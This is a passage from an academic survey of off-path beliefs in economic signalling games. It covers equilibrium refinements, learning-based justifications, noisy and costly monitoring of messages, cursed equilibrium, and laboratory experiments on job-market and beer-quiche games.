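A stronger defence relies on strategic stability, which involves no speeches. The earlier example with mistakes showed that pooling at zero breaks up if rare mistakes at a suitable education level come almost entirely from high types. With p = 0.1, mistakes at 0.15 have this effect. What happens after the high types leave doesn't matter, because stability depends only on whether the market can stay near the original equilibrium.

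It answers the charge of inconsistency but leaves the prediction open to doubt. A reader can accept that pooling fails against one particular pattern of mistakes without expecting workers to settle on an outcome that makes them all worse off. Wolitzky considers the classic refinements important despite the critique, and lists models of how people learn to play the game among the approaches that avoid it.

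### Reading a deviation as the choice of a group

Grossman and Perry, in *Perfect sequential equilibrium* (1986), restrict off-path beliefs more tightly than the intuitive criterion does. In a signalling game, the receiver looks for a group of types that could account for the unexpected message. If the receiver believes that this group sent it, with its members in their original proportions, then every type in the group must gain from sending it and every other type must not. An equilibrium fails if such a group exists. (Types that are exactly indifferent may belong to the group in smaller proportions.)

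With p = 0.1, pooling at zero fails because only high types would gain by choosing an education of 0.15 if the employer attributed that choice to high types alone. The least-cost separating outcome fails too. If the employer believes that both types would choose an education of 0.1, it pays a wage of 1.9 at that level. Low types would then get 1.8 instead of 1, and high types 1.85 instead of 1.5, so both would choose it, as the employer believes. Every other equilibrium fails in the same way as pooling at zero, because some unused education level could benefit only high types, so no perfect sequential equilibrium exists.

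The problem disappears when p is at least 0.5. High types would then earn at most 1.5 if they shared a wage with all the low types, so they wouldn't join a group deviation from the separating outcome. Zeng's comparison of refinements lists no survivor for this example, which is correct only when p is below 0.5.

Grossman and Perry's test allows for deviations that benefit every type, but Stiglitz's objection still applies because the test rejects pooling using the same claim about high types that he showed to be inconsistent.

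Cai and colleagues give another reason to consider groups. Suppose some consultants have the same signalling costs but differ in productivity. If they know their own productivity, any message that attracts the more productive ones also attracts the others, so no claim to be more productive is credible and the intuitive criterion rejects nothing. If they don't know it, they count as a single type and the criterion works as usual, even though an outside observer could not tell this market from the first.

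Their local credibility test is a weaker version of Grossman and Perry's. It considers only groups whose equilibrium messages are the nearest ones above and below the unexpected message. This makes little difference with two types. An education of 0.1 lies between the separating messages, 0 and 1, so the test considers both types, and the separating outcome fails when p is below 0.5. Since no other equilibrium passes either, Cai and colleagues say that the test at least doesn't rule out pooling in favour of separation, but this is a small advantage because pooling still fails.

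Eső and Schummer's credible deviations also come from groups, but the sender can't count on the receiver to assume the original proportions. Eső and Schummer defend this caution with a game about an MBA. Half the workers are quantitative and half are not. Without an MBA, the worker and the employer each get 2. With one, the payoffs depend on the job that the employer then offers:

| Job after an MBA | Quantitative worker gets | Other worker gets | Employer gets from a quantitative worker | Employer gets from another worker |
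|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of human resources | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Chief financial officer | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Assistant, with a raise | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In one equilibrium nobody gets an MBA, because the employer would assume that anyone with one was a non-quantitative worker and offer the human resources job. This equilibrium passes the intuitive criterion and D1, and is even strategically stable. Under Grossman and Perry's test, two groups could explain an unexpected MBA. If only quantitative workers got one, the employer would make them chief financial officer, and only they would gain. If both types got one, the employer would offer the assistant's job, and both would gain. Eső and Schummer find it inconsistent to assume the original proportions of the two types in the second case, because that ignores the possibility that only quantitative workers are deviating. Under their test the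 second group is not credible, because an employer who thought the worker likely enough to be non-quantitative would offer the human resources job. Only the first group remains credible, so the equilibrium fails their test.

In the job market, separation survives the test because of the same caution. If both types deviated together to an education of 0.1, the employer might believe the worker was the low type and pay 1. Low types would then get 0.9, so they couldn't be sure of gaining. Pooling is still vulnerable, because the group deviating to 0.15 contains only high types. The test therefore avoids the non-existence problem in such games, but when p = 0.1 it still selects separation, the result Stiglitz objected to. In other games, every equilibrium may be vulnerable to some credible deviation, and Eső and Schummer offer their test as a check on robustness rather than a general way to select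 an equilibrium.

### Reading a message through another equilibrium

If employers change what they believe about an education of 0.15, they must also adjust their beliefs about an education of zero, and once all these beliefs are consistent with each other, they describe another equilibrium. The critique therefore suggests a different requirement, that the receiver accept a new reading of a message only if some complete equilibrium supports it.

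Mailath, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite (1993), in *Belief-based refinements in signalling games*, turn this into a test. Suppose nobody sends a certain message in one equilibrium, but some types send it in a second. Suppose also that all of these types are at least as well off in the second equilibrium, and at least one is better off. The receiver should then believe that the message came from these types, in proportion to their prior probabilities, though types that are indifferent between the two equilibria may get less weight. If the first equilibrium relies on a different belief, the second defeats it. An equilibrium that no other defeats is called undefeated.

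With p = 0.1, pooling at an education level of 0.1 can defeat the separating outcome. Nobody chooses 0.1 in the separating outcome, and both types would be better off pooling there, with payoffs of 1.8 and 1.85. The employer should therefore put a probability of 0.9 on the high type after seeing 0.1, but the separating outcome survives only if this probability is at most 0.1. Pooling at zero can't defeat the separating outcome directly, because workers choose zero education in both, but it does defeat pooling at any positive level. Nothing defeats pooling at zero, because no other equilibrium gives either type as much as 1.9.

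When p is above 0.5, only the least-cost separating outcome survives. In that outcome, an education of 1 identifies high types and gives them a higher payoff than they get in any other equilibrium. High types therefore get the larger of 1.5 and 2 − p, which removes the jump at p = 0. However, there is now a jump at p = 0.5. As p falls past that point, the selected outcome switches from separation to pooling, and the low type's payoff rises from 1 to 1.5.

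Mailath and colleagues prove that undefeated equilibria exist in a broad class of signalling games, but a game may have several. In the three-type job market with probabilities 0.35, 0.20 and 0.45, Zeng's comparison leaves two outcomes undefeated. In the first, all three types get no education and a wage of 2.1. In the second, type 1 gets no education while types 2 and 3 share an education of 1.69 and a wage of 2.69, and the three payoffs are 1, 1.85 and 2.13. (Zeng gives the shared education as 1.1, but type 1 would copy the other types at that level, and the payoffs match an education of 1.69.) Type 3 prefers the second outcome, but type 2 prefers the first, so neither defeats the other.

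Zeng's own test, persuasiveness, settles such disagreements by considering what type 2 would do if type 3 left. Once type 3 has moved from zero to 1.69, the employer knows that an uneducated worker is type 1 or type 2 and pays 1.36. Type 2 prefers the 1.85 it would get at 1.69, so it follows. The reverse argument fails because if type 2 left the shared level for zero, the wage at 1.69 would rise to 3, and type 3 would get 2.44 and stay. The second outcome is therefore more persuasive than pooling. The reasoning resembles the unravelling of silence in disclosure games.

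In games like the job market, Zeng proves that one equilibrium, unique up to the sender's payoffs, is more persuasive than every other equilibrium in pure strategies. It gives the highest type the most that type can get in any of them, with ties broken in favour of the next highest type, and so on down. With two types, this means pooling at zero when p is at most 0.5 and least-cost separation otherwise. The test can select an equilibrium with lower welfare. With p = 0.6, it selects separation because high types get 1.5 instead of the 1.4 they get under pooling, although the average payoff falls from 1.4 to 1.2.

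Persuasiveness can also change how the receiver interprets a message that senders already use. Zeng applies it to a version of Cho and Sobel's game with only two messages, education of 0 or 1. Productivity is 2/3 or 1 with equal probability, and education costs the low type 1/2 and the high type 1/4. Under separation the low type gets 2/3 and the high type gets 3/4, while both get 5/6 if they pool at zero. No message is off path under separation, so neither D1 nor the undefeated test can reject it. Persuasiveness can, because both types would be better off if the employer interpreted zero education as it does in the pooling equilibrium.

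This goes further than the critique requires. Under separation, employers correctly believe that uneducated workers are low types, and in Spence's market they would have a record of such workers to prove it. Zeng suggests that the receiver can reach the new reading by introspection, since the sender moves first and would like to play the better equilibrium. But no deviation has occurred to prompt this thought, and an employer with that record would need a reason to believe that high types had suddenly joined the uneducated workers.

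Comparisons between equilibria can also go round in circles. In a game that Zeng takes from Mailath and colleagues, three equally likely types can each opt out or send one of three messages. It has four equilibria:

| Equilibrium | Type 1 gets | Type 2 gets | Type 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: types 1 and 3 share the first message | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| B: types 1 and 2 share the second message | 4 | 5 | 2 |
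| C: types 2 and 3 share the third message | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| D: every type opts out | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The two types that share a message in A both prefer A to B, so A beats B. In the same way, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D. No equilibrium is undefeated and none is most persuasive, while the intuitive criterion and D1 accept all four. Zeng argues that people might well play D, because a receiver who sees one of the three messages always has reason to doubt that both types supposed to send it would do so. Choosing D may be sensible in this game, but every other equilibrium beats it, and the definition of persuasiveness includes no rule for when to reverse the ranking.

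### When employers make the first offer

Economists had met the same difficulty in screening models, where the uninformed side moves first and offers contracts. Kreps and Sobel survey these models, which began with insurance, but their logic also applies to the job market. Suppose p = 0.1 and employers offer combinations of education and wages.

If the existing contracts are the separating ones, a new employer can offer 1.8 to workers without education. Both types accept, and because their average productivity is 1.9, the employer makes a profit. If everyone instead earns 1.9 without education, a new employer can offer 1.99 for an education of 0.15. This gives high types 1.915 and low types 1.84, so it attracts only high types and is also profitable. Neither outcome is an equilibrium, for the same reasons that both fail Grossman and Perry's test.

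Economists proposed two solutions, which differ in what they assume happens after the new offer. Wilson counted an offer as a threat to an equilibrium only if it would still make money after other employers had withdrawn their loss-making contracts. The offer of 1.99 fails this test. Once it has taken the high types, an employer who pays 1.9 to uneducated workers loses money and withdraws. The low types then accept the new offer too, and the new employer is paying 1.99 for workers who are worth 1.9 on average, so pooling survives. Riley instead let rivals respond with further offers. If one employer offers 1.8 without education, a rival can offer 1.9 for an education of 0.15 and take the high types, which leaves the first employer paying 1.8 to workers worth 1. The prospect of this loss deters the first offer, so separation survives.

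Wilson, like Stiglitz, considers what the low types would do next. Zeng notes this similarity and finds that persuasiveness selects Wilson's outcome, so the prediction no longer depends on whether workers or employers move first.

### What becomes of the lowest-type belief

The older tests and the newer ones can disagree about when the lowest-type belief is reasonable. With p = 0.1, they treat two unexpected messages as follows:

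| Test | Education of 0.15 when everyone pools at zero | Education of 0.1 under least-cost separation |
|---|---|---|
| Intuitive criterion | Must believe in the high type | May believe in the lowest type |
| D1 | Must believe in the high type | Must believe in the lowest type |
| Perfect sequential equilibrium | Must believe in the high type | Must keep the prior |
| Undefeated equilibrium | May believe in the lowest type | Must keep the prior |

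The undefeated test lets the employer keep the lowest-type belief after an education of 0.15, because neither type would do better in another equilibrium where it chooses 0.15. If both types pooled at that level, they would get 1.75 and 1.825, which is less than the 1.9 they already get. In the separating outcome, the test rules out the lowest-type belief after an education of 0.1, because both types would prefer to pool at 0.1. Whether the test allows a belief can also depend on p. When p = 0.8, the employer may no longer attribute an education of 1 to the low type in the pooling equilibrium, because high types choose that level in a separating equilibrium they prefer.

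Eső and Schummer's test keeps the pessimism but confines it to the lowest type in the group that might be deviating.

Persuasiveness does not directly restrict off-path beliefs. Zeng uses the lowest-type belief to support both pooling at zero and least-cost separation, then chooses between them by comparing payoffs. The lowest-type belief suits this kind of test because the test has to compare each equilibrium outcome with all the others, and a more optimistic off-path belief might fail to support some of them.

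## Off-path beliefs derived from learning, noise and limited inference

The tests described so far specify what the receiver should conclude from a message that nobody sends. Another approach derives the belief from how the receiver might come to see such a message. Newcomers may send it as an experiment. The receiver may misread another message as this one, or may not look closely enough to notice it. Receivers may also be poor at working out which types send which messages. Some of these explanations rule out the lowest-type belief, while others lead to it.

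### Senders who experiment

*Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games* (Fudenberg and He, 2017) starts with a small example. A sender can stay out, which gives both players 0, or go in, after which the receiver plays Up or Down.

| Sender who goes in | Sender gets from Up | Sender gets from Down | Receiver gets from Up | Receiver gets from Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High type | 2 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
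| Low type | 1 | −3 | −1 | 0 |

The two types are equally likely. The receiver plays Up if it believes the probability of the high type is above 1/3, so the lowest-type belief keeps both types out. This equilibrium passes the intuitive criterion but fails D1.

Suppose a receiver and one sender of each type play the game repeatedly. The receiver sees what both types do in each round, but a sender learns how the receiver responds only by going in. In one numerical case, both senders initially think Down is slightly more likely than Up, and the receiver initially thinks a sender who goes in is the high type with probability 1/4.

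If senders care only about the current round, even the high type expects to lose about 0.1 by entering. Both types therefore stay out forever, and the receiver keeps its pessimistic belief because it never sees evidence against it, like Spence's employer who never meets an educated worker.

Patient senders will accept some early losses for the chance of a good payoff in every later round. If they value a payoff in the next round at least 92 per cent as much as the same payoff now, the high type ends up going in every time and the receiver plays Up. The high type always gets 1 more than the low type from going in, so it never stops going in before the low type does. By the time the high type has gone in twice, the receiver believes the sender is the high type with a probability of at least 3/8 and plays Up from then on.

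In Fudenberg and He's main model, large populations of senders and receivers meet at random, and newcomers replace those who die each period. Everyone learns only from their own matches, and receivers find out each sender's type afterwards. New senders try unusual messages to see how receivers respond. When lives are long, these experiments are a tiny share of all play, but an experienced receiver may still have seen many of them.

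### Type compatibility

A message m is more *type-compatible* with type t′ than with type t″ if t′ strictly prefers m to every other message whenever t″ is willing to send it. This must hold for every plan of responses the receiver could have. Fudenberg and He prove that t′ then sends m at least as often as t″ over a lifetime, although the two types run different experiments and so come to expect different responses. Experienced receivers therefore do not treat m as evidence for t″:

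μ(t″ | m) / μ(t′ | m) ≤ π(t″) / π(t′).

The bound applies only if t′ could gain from m under some response. Otherwise t′ may try m so rarely that receivers never learn who sends it.

In beer and quiche, beer is more compatible with the surly type. When everyone eats quiche, learning therefore keeps the odds that a beer drinker is wimpy at or below the prior odds of 1 to 9, which rules out the lowest-type belief. The receiver doesn't fight, so surly senders switch to beer.

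The prior always satisfies these bounds, so they can't rule out an equilibrium that the prior belief supports, such as the one in Rasmusen's example where nobody gets educated.

Fudenberg and He get a stronger result for equilibria in which the receiver has a strict preference after every message that senders use. Types that could only lose by sending an unexpected message try it far less often than types that could gain. Receivers therefore learn to rule out the types that could only lose, as the intuitive criterion requires, so pooling fails in Rasmusen's example after all. When everyone drinks beer, the same result leads to the lowest-type belief, because wimpy senders do almost all the experimenting with quiche and receivers learn to fight anyone who orders it.

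Compatibility restricts beliefs less when there are more than two education levels. Suppose the levels in the two-type job market are 0, 0.5 and 1. If the corresponding wages are 1, 1.5 and 2, the low type is willing to choose 0.5, but the high type prefers 1. If the wages are 1, 1.25 and 1.5, the high type is willing to choose 0.5, but the low type prefers 0. So the middle level is not more compatible with either type. Both types could also gain by deviating to it from the least-cost separating outcome if the wage were high enough, so the employer may still attribute it to the low type. These learning results only permit that belief, whereas D1 required it.

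### When players know each other's payoffs

*Payoff Information and Learning in Signaling Games* adds the assumption that players know each other's payoffs. Senders then don't experiment in the hope of a response that no belief could justify, so compatibility has to hold only for the remaining responses. In a *rationality-compatible equilibrium*, every response to an unexpected message is optimal under some belief that satisfies the resulting bounds and excludes types for which the message is equilibrium-dominated. The bounds don't apply if the message is equilibrium-dominated for every type. When receivers have strict preferences on the path, only these equilibria can result from patient learning.

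One example has a high type with probability 3/4 and a low type with probability 1/4. The sender chooses between two messages, and the receiver responds generously or harshly:

| Message and response | High type gets | Low type gets | Receiver gets from the high type | Receiver gets from the low type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual message, generous | 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Usual message, harsh | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
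| Unusual message, generous | 7 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Unusual message, harsh | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the equilibrium, both types send the usual message and get the generous response. The receiver would respond harshly to the unusual message, which makes sense only if the receiver believes the sender is the low type with probability at least 1/2. The intuitive criterion allows this belief, since either type could get 7 from the unusual message.

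But the low type gets 2 more than the high type from the usual message, whatever the response, and the same as the high type from the unusual one. So whenever the low type is willing to send the unusual message, the high type strictly prefers it. After the unusual message, the probability of the low type can therefore be at most 1/4. The receiver then has to respond generously, so both types switch to the unusual message and the equilibrium fails.

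Every divine equilibrium is rationality-compatible, but the converse is false. One reason is that an experimenting sender may have a third message to try, as in Battigalli and Catonini's example with the master's and the doctorate.

The lowest-type belief passes the learning test in an example where workers choose between no degree, college and a PhD. The two types are equally likely, and both value low, medium and high wages at 0, 6 and 9. College adds 2 to the more able type's payoff and 1 to the less able type's, while a PhD subtracts 2 and 4. In one equilibrium, everyone gets a PhD and a medium wage because employers would assume that anyone with less education was the less able type and pay them a low wage. The more able type gets 4 and the less able type gets 2, compared with 2 and 1 if they deviated to college.

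The PhD pooling equilibrium is rationality-compatible, but that doesn't prove that learning can lead to it. The paper does prove that learning can lead to another equilibrium, where everyone goes to college and earns the medium wage. In that equilibrium, no response that the compatibility bounds allow would tempt either type to deviate. By contrast, under PhD pooling, an employer who kept the prior after meeting a worker without a degree would pay a medium wage, which would tempt the less able type to drop out.

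A pessimistic belief can also persist because senders know the receiver's payoffs. If no reasonable response would make a message worthwhile, senders never try it. Receivers then keep their initial belief about who would send it, which may be that only the lowest type would.

### Senders who explain themselves

In *Justified Communication Equilibrium*, Clark and Fudenberg (2021) let senders add a costless statement about their type to the message. Receivers are initially trusting, which roughly means they believe such a statement unless they have seen senders make it falsely. Senders also play many more times than receivers do, so a receiver nearly always meets senders who have finished experimenting.

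A type is *justified* for an unexpected message if some mixture of responses would make it willing to send the message without making any other type strictly better off. Each response in the mixture must be optimal under some belief. In a stable outcome no type can strictly gain from the message, so only justified types can be willing to send it. Receivers therefore rarely encounter false claims to be a justified type, and they keep trusting such claims. In a justified communication equilibrium, each message has at least one statement that leads receivers to respond as if the sender were a justified type.

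Receivers can therefore hold the lowest-type belief when the lowest type is justified. In what Clark and Fudenberg call co-monotonic games, this test is essentially equivalent to D1, so it gives a learning argument for the least-cost separating outcome in many of these games. The argument also avoids the Stiglitz critique, because senders actually make these speeches and receivers learn from experience how to respond.

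### Receivers who disagree

Senders who meet receivers at random may face a mixture of responses that no single receiver would choose. Clark and Fudenberg show why this matters with a variant of the earlier hiring game. A firm gets 0 if it doesn't hire, and otherwise the payoffs are:

| Worker's effort | High-quality firm gets | Medium-quality firm gets | Low-quality firm gets | Worker gets from a high-, medium- or low-quality firm |
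|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2, 1 or −8 |
| Medium | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0, 0 or 0 |
| Low | −5 | −4 | −1 | −3, −2 or 4 |

High effort is optimal only if the probability of a low-quality firm is at most 1/5, and low effort only if it is at least 1/3, so no single belief justifies both. But suppose a fifth of workers are optimistic and would exert high effort, while the rest are pessimistic and would exert low effort. A low-quality firm then breaks even by hiring, a medium-quality firm loses 1.6 and a high-quality firm loses 0.8.

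The low-quality firm is therefore justified, and the equilibrium in which no firm hires survives with the lowest-type belief. D1 rejects this equilibrium because D1 allows only mixtures that a single worker might choose, and the medium-quality firm strictly gains under any such mixture that makes the low-quality firm willing to hire. In the original hiring game, by contrast, D1 accepts the equilibrium without hiring, but justified communication equilibrium and the never-a-weak-best-response test both reject it.

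Fudenberg and He allow for such disagreement in a weaker form of perfect Bayesian equilibrium with *heterogeneous off-path beliefs*. Each response to an unexpected message must be optimal under some belief, but that belief can differ between responses. If the premises of the theorem about lowest-type beliefs hold, allowing disagreement adds no new outcomes, because receivers who all hold the lowest-type belief can deter any deviation that disagreeing receivers can deter.

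### Messages seen through noise

When receivers observe messages with error, they may never see anything unexpected. In the labour-market model of *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), workers choose how much effort to put into a signal, but random noise means that any effort can produce any signal. Employers never see the effort, so the model doesn't need off-path beliefs about it.

Suppose half the workers are low types with no education, the rest are high types with an education of 1, and the employer's reading of education has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the high type is about 0.007 at a reading of 0.3, 0.5 at a reading of 0.5, and 0.993 at a reading of 0.7. The employer can therefore be almost certain that a worker with a low reading is the low type. But readings above 1 make the high type even more likely, so the employer can't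 believe that a worker who appears overeducated is the low type.

Noise is a bigger problem for pooling. If everyone eats quiche and the receiver seems to see beer, the observation must be a mistake and carries no information. The receiver keeps the prior and doesn't fight, so surly senders switch to beer. The same reasoning seems to rule out the equilibrium where everyone drinks beer.

Bearman (2023), in *Signaling Games with Costly Monitoring*, recounts a similar debate about games in which one player moves first and the other observes the move with error. Bagwell argued in 1995 that even a small error destroys the first mover's advantage, because the second player dismisses any surprising observation as a mistake. Van Damme and Hurkens replied that Bagwell had relied too much on equilibria in which players don't randomise, and found a mixed equilibrium close to the original one.

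There is also a mixed equilibrium close to the one where everyone drinks beer. If the receiver misreads one order in a hundred, about 8 per cent of wimpy senders order quiche, and the receiver fights about half of the senders who appear to have ordered it. The receiver thinks these senders are equally likely to be wimpy or surly, because many are surly beer drinkers whose orders the receiver misread. An even chance that the sender is wimpy is just enough to justify fighting, and is far from certainty that the sender is the lowest type. There is no such equilibrium near the one where everyone eats quiche, because only surly senders would be willing to try beer there, so an apparent beer drinker would be even less likely than average to be wimpy.

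### Receivers who must pay to look

Checking what a sender did can take time or money. Denti (2021), in *Costly monitoring in signaling games*, lets the receiver choose how closely to look, with more information costing more. The receiver never acquires information whose only use is to detect a message that nobody sends. Even if the sender deviates, the receiver sees nothing they thought impossible, so Bayes' rule always applies. Denti proves that restrictions on off-path beliefs then don't change the set of equilibrium outcomes.

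In beer and quiche, suppose the receiver can find out what the sender ordered only by giving up 0.005 of their payoff. If everyone eats quiche, the receiver has no reason to check, so they can't single out beer drinkers for a fight. Surly senders then order beer, so everyone eating quiche is no longer an equilibrium.

Everyone drinking beer isn't an equilibrium either, but there is an equilibrium in which almost everyone does. The receiver checks half the time and fights only if they find quiche, and 5 per cent of wimpy senders order it. These senders get 3 if the receiver doesn't check and 1 if they do, an average of 2, which is what they would get from beer. One sender in ten is wimpy, so a check has a 0.005 chance of finding a wimpy quiche eater, and the expected benefit of checking exactly equals its cost. The lowest-type belief here comes from Bayes' rule, because only wimpy senders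 order quiche and a receiver who finds it is therefore certain that the sender is wimpy.

As the cost falls to zero, so does the share of wimpy senders who order quiche. Denti shows that equilibria with costly monitoring approach only one outcome in this limit, in which everyone drinks beer. To keep surly senders eating quiche, the receiver would have to check for beer. Checking would be worthwhile only if wimpy senders sometimes ordered beer, and they never would. Bearman proves more generally that, when costs are small, the game has an equilibrium close to any pooling equilibrium whose index, a number from topology, is not zero. The same is true of some pooling equilibria with an index of zero.

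Denti's test also rejects the settlement-game equilibrium in which every defendant offers 5, even when negligence is common enough for that equilibrium to satisfy divinity. The plaintiff would check for low offers only if negligent defendants sometimes made them. But if negligent defendants were willing to risk a low offer, all the others would strictly prefer to make one.

A receiver can deter a deviation without monitoring the sender if their ordinary response already makes the deviation unattractive. In one of Denti's examples, this preserves an equilibrium that the intuitive criterion rejects. In another, no belief would justify that response to the deviation, but the receiver gives it because they never notice that the sender deviated. Inattention can therefore deter deviations that even the lowest-type belief would not.

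Separating equilibria are less fragile because the receiver learns something useful by looking. In the job market with equal numbers of each type, a single employer would pay up to 0.25 to tell the types apart. Bilancini and Boncinelli (2018), in *Signaling with costly acquisition of signals*, find that the set of separating equilibria doesn't change if the cost of looking is small enough relative to the value of the information. In their model the receiver sees either the exact message or nothing. An employer who has paid would notice an education of 1.2 and could still attribute it to the low type. With Denti's more flexible monitoring, the employer might buy only a test of whether education reaches 1.5. A worker with 1.2 would fail it and earn the same wage as a worker with no education.

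### Receivers who learn too little from messages

People often underestimate how much others' behaviour depends on what they know, a mistake that economists call cursedness. Lin and Tan (2025), in *Cursed Job Market Signaling*, apply an equilibrium concept built on this mistake, cursed sequential equilibrium, to Spence's model. The receiver thinks that with probability χ the sender ignores their own type and sends each message as often as the average sender does. After a message that senders use, the receiver's belief is

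μ(t | m) = χ π(t) + (1 − χ) × (the belief from Bayes' rule).

After an unsent message, trembles no longer justify every belief, because the receiver misreads the trembles in the same way. Each type keeps a probability of at least χπ(t), so the receiver can be certain of the lowest type only if χ is zero. In beer and quiche, the receiver's belief that the sender is wimpy after an unexpected order is at most 1 − 0.9χ. When χ is above 5/9, this bound is below one half, so the receiver never fights.

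In the job market with types in proportions p and 1 − p, the harshest belief puts probability χ(1 − p) on the high type. This belief now plays the role of the lowest-type belief, and an employer who holds it pays 1 + χ(1 − p). A separating low type also earns this wage, while the high type earns 2 − χp. The gap between the two wages is 1 − χ, so the high type's education can be anywhere from 1 − χ to 2(1 − χ). Pooling is possible up to (1 − χ)(1 − p). With p = 0.5, this gives:

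| χ | Wage without education, separating | Wage of the high type, separating | Education of the high type, separating | Highest pooling level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1 to 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 1.90 | 0.8 to 1.6 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 1.45 | 1.55 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 1 | – | – | none | 0 |

In the earlier case, separation was impossible when the employer gave the high type even a small fixed probability after every unused education level. Separation is possible here because a cursed employer makes the same mistake about workers with no education, so low types can benefit from the mistake without studying.

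Lin and Tan point out that separation is possible for every χ below 1, so less education is needed to reveal a worker's type when employers are cursed. When χ is 1, employers ignore education and nobody gets any. Lin and Tan also adapt the intuitive criterion, so that types with nothing to gain from an unexpected message get the smallest probability that cursedness allows instead of zero. For every χ below 1, this version selects the separating outcome with the least education, 1 − χ. With χ = 0.2 and p = 0.5, the high type chooses 0.8 units of education and gets a payoff of 1.5, the same payoff as without cursedness, while the low type gets 1.1 instead of 1.

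## What laboratory subjects infer from unexpected messages

A receiver's response to a message hints at what the receiver believes. In the beer-quiche game, a receiver who fights a beer drinker presumably thinks the sender is at least as likely to be wimpy as surly. Since the 1980s, economists have paid subjects to play signalling games like this one. The results show whether receivers suspect the lowest type and whether play settles on the equilibria that refinements select.

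### Testing each refinement against the next

Banks, Camerer and Porter (1990), in *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games*, designed six games, each with two pooling equilibria. In every game, one equilibrium passes a test that the other fails, and the test gets stricter from game to game. They ran 13 sessions with students from three universities and technical staff from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In each round, six subjects played in three random, anonymous pairs, and the sender was equally likely to be either type. A group usually played a game for ten rounds before moving on to another. Subjects earned an average of about 20 dollars.

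| Test that separates the two equilibria | Passing equilibrium, rounds 1–5 | Passing equilibrium, rounds 6–10 | Failing equilibrium, rounds 1–5 | Failing equilibrium, rounds 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential equilibrium | 63% | 73% | 12% | 22% |
| Intuitive criterion | 53% | 68% | 13% | 3% |
| Divinity | 37% | 43% | 22% | 10% |
| Universal divinity | 28% | 37% | 32% | 32% |
| Never a weak best response | 30% | 20% | 35% | 43% |
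| Strategic stability | 59% | 56% | 13% | 6% |

The remaining outcomes fit neither equilibrium.

The game that tests the intuitive criterion also tests the lowest-type belief. Leaving out a third message and the responses that no belief justifies, its payoffs are:

| Message and response | Type 1 gets | Type 2 gets | Receiver gets from type 1 | Receiver gets from type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, harsh | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
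| A, mild | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| B, harsh | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B, mild | 3 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

Both types can pool on A or on B and get the mild response. Pooling on B requires the receiver to respond harshly to A, which makes sense only if the receiver puts a probability above 2/3 on the sender being type 1, the lowest type. But type 1 gets 3 from pooling on B and could get at most 2 from A, so the intuitive criterion rejects this belief.

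In the last five rounds, 65 of the 90 senders chose A, and only two receivers responded harshly to it. The others didn't act on the lowest-type belief, which would have been wrong because 45 of the 65 senders were type 2. Most receivers responded harshly to B, as they should if they attribute B to type 1. One group of six played this game for twenty rounds, and every outcome in the last ten was the equilibrium that passes the criterion.

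The stricter tests were less successful, and success in one game didn't carry over to others. Both equilibria in the divinity game pass the intuitive criterion, yet together they accounted for only 53 per cent of outcomes in the later rounds. The passing equilibrium is strategically stable in all six games, but it was common in only three.

Payoffs may explain some of this. In the stability game, both types of sender get 3 in the stable equilibrium and 2 in the other. In the universal divinity game, both types get 2 in the equilibrium that passes and 3 in the one that fails, and subjects reached the two about equally often. When the types prefer different equilibria, each tends to send the message used in its preferred equilibrium, so senders separate where theory predicts pooling. In the game with messages A and B, for example, 90 per cent of type 2 senders chose A but only half of type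 1 senders did. Banks and colleagues attribute most non-equilibrium outcomes to senders rather than receivers.

### Settling on an equilibrium that the criterion rejects

Brandts and Holt got a less favourable result for the intuitive criterion in 1992, with a small version of the job market. Suehiro (末廣, 2007), in *シグナリング・ゲーム実験における均衡と均衡化*, a Japanese review of signalling experiments, gives the details. A third of workers are low types. A worker chooses whether to get educated, and the employer then assigns a manager's job or a routine one. The employer earns more by making high types managers and giving low types the routine job. The two most informative versions of the game give workers these payoffs, among others:

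| Worker | Manager without education | Manager with education | Routine job with education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, low type | 140 | 100 | 20 |
| Version 1, high type | 120 | 140 | 60 |
| Version 2, low type | 190 | 160 | 100 |
| Version 2, high type | 160 | 190 | 10 |

Both versions have an equilibrium in which everyone gets educated and one in which nobody does, and everyone becomes a manager in either case. The equilibrium without education holds only if the employer believes an educated worker is at least 50% likely to be the low type. The low type could only lose by getting educated, so the intuitive criterion rejects this equilibrium in both versions.

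Two groups of eight subjects played version 1 for eight rounds. At first, every high type got educated and 79 per cent of low types didn't. Employers gave the manager's job to 98 per cent of educated workers and the routine job to 74 per cent of uneducated workers. Low types then copied the high types, and play settled on education for everyone, as the criterion predicts.

Two groups of twelve played version 2 for twelve rounds, and the early pattern was reversed. In the first six rounds, 61 per cent of high types went without education, while 52 per cent of low types got it. Employers gave the manager's job to 85 per cent of uneducated workers but only 45 per cent of educated ones. In the last six rounds, more than two thirds of outcomes matched the equilibrium that the criterion rejects.

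Suehiro explains both starting points by supposing that workers initially consider the two jobs equally likely, whether or not they get an education. In version 2, a low type would therefore expect 130 on average with education and 100 without it, while high types do better without education. Most employers recognised which choice was more typical of high types and rewarded it, and the low types then switched to that choice. Where this process starts can depend on different payoffs from those that determine which equilibrium passes the criterion.

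Employers in version 2 were more suspicious of education than the evidence warranted. In the first six rounds, 31 workers got educated, and 11 of them (35 per cent) were low types. That is close to the prior of one third, so an employer who knew this should have made educated workers managers. Instead, employers gave 17 of the 31 the routine job. At those rates, an educated high type earned about 91 on average, while an uneducated one earned more than 130, so high types had good reason to stop getting educated. In the last six rounds, only 16 workers got educated, and nine of them were low types, just enough to justify the employers' suspicion.

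This seems to support pessimistic off-path beliefs, but it's weak evidence for the lowest-type belief. An employer needs to be only 50 per cent sure that a worker is the low type to prefer assigning the routine job, and even in the last six rounds 7 of the 16 educated workers became managers.

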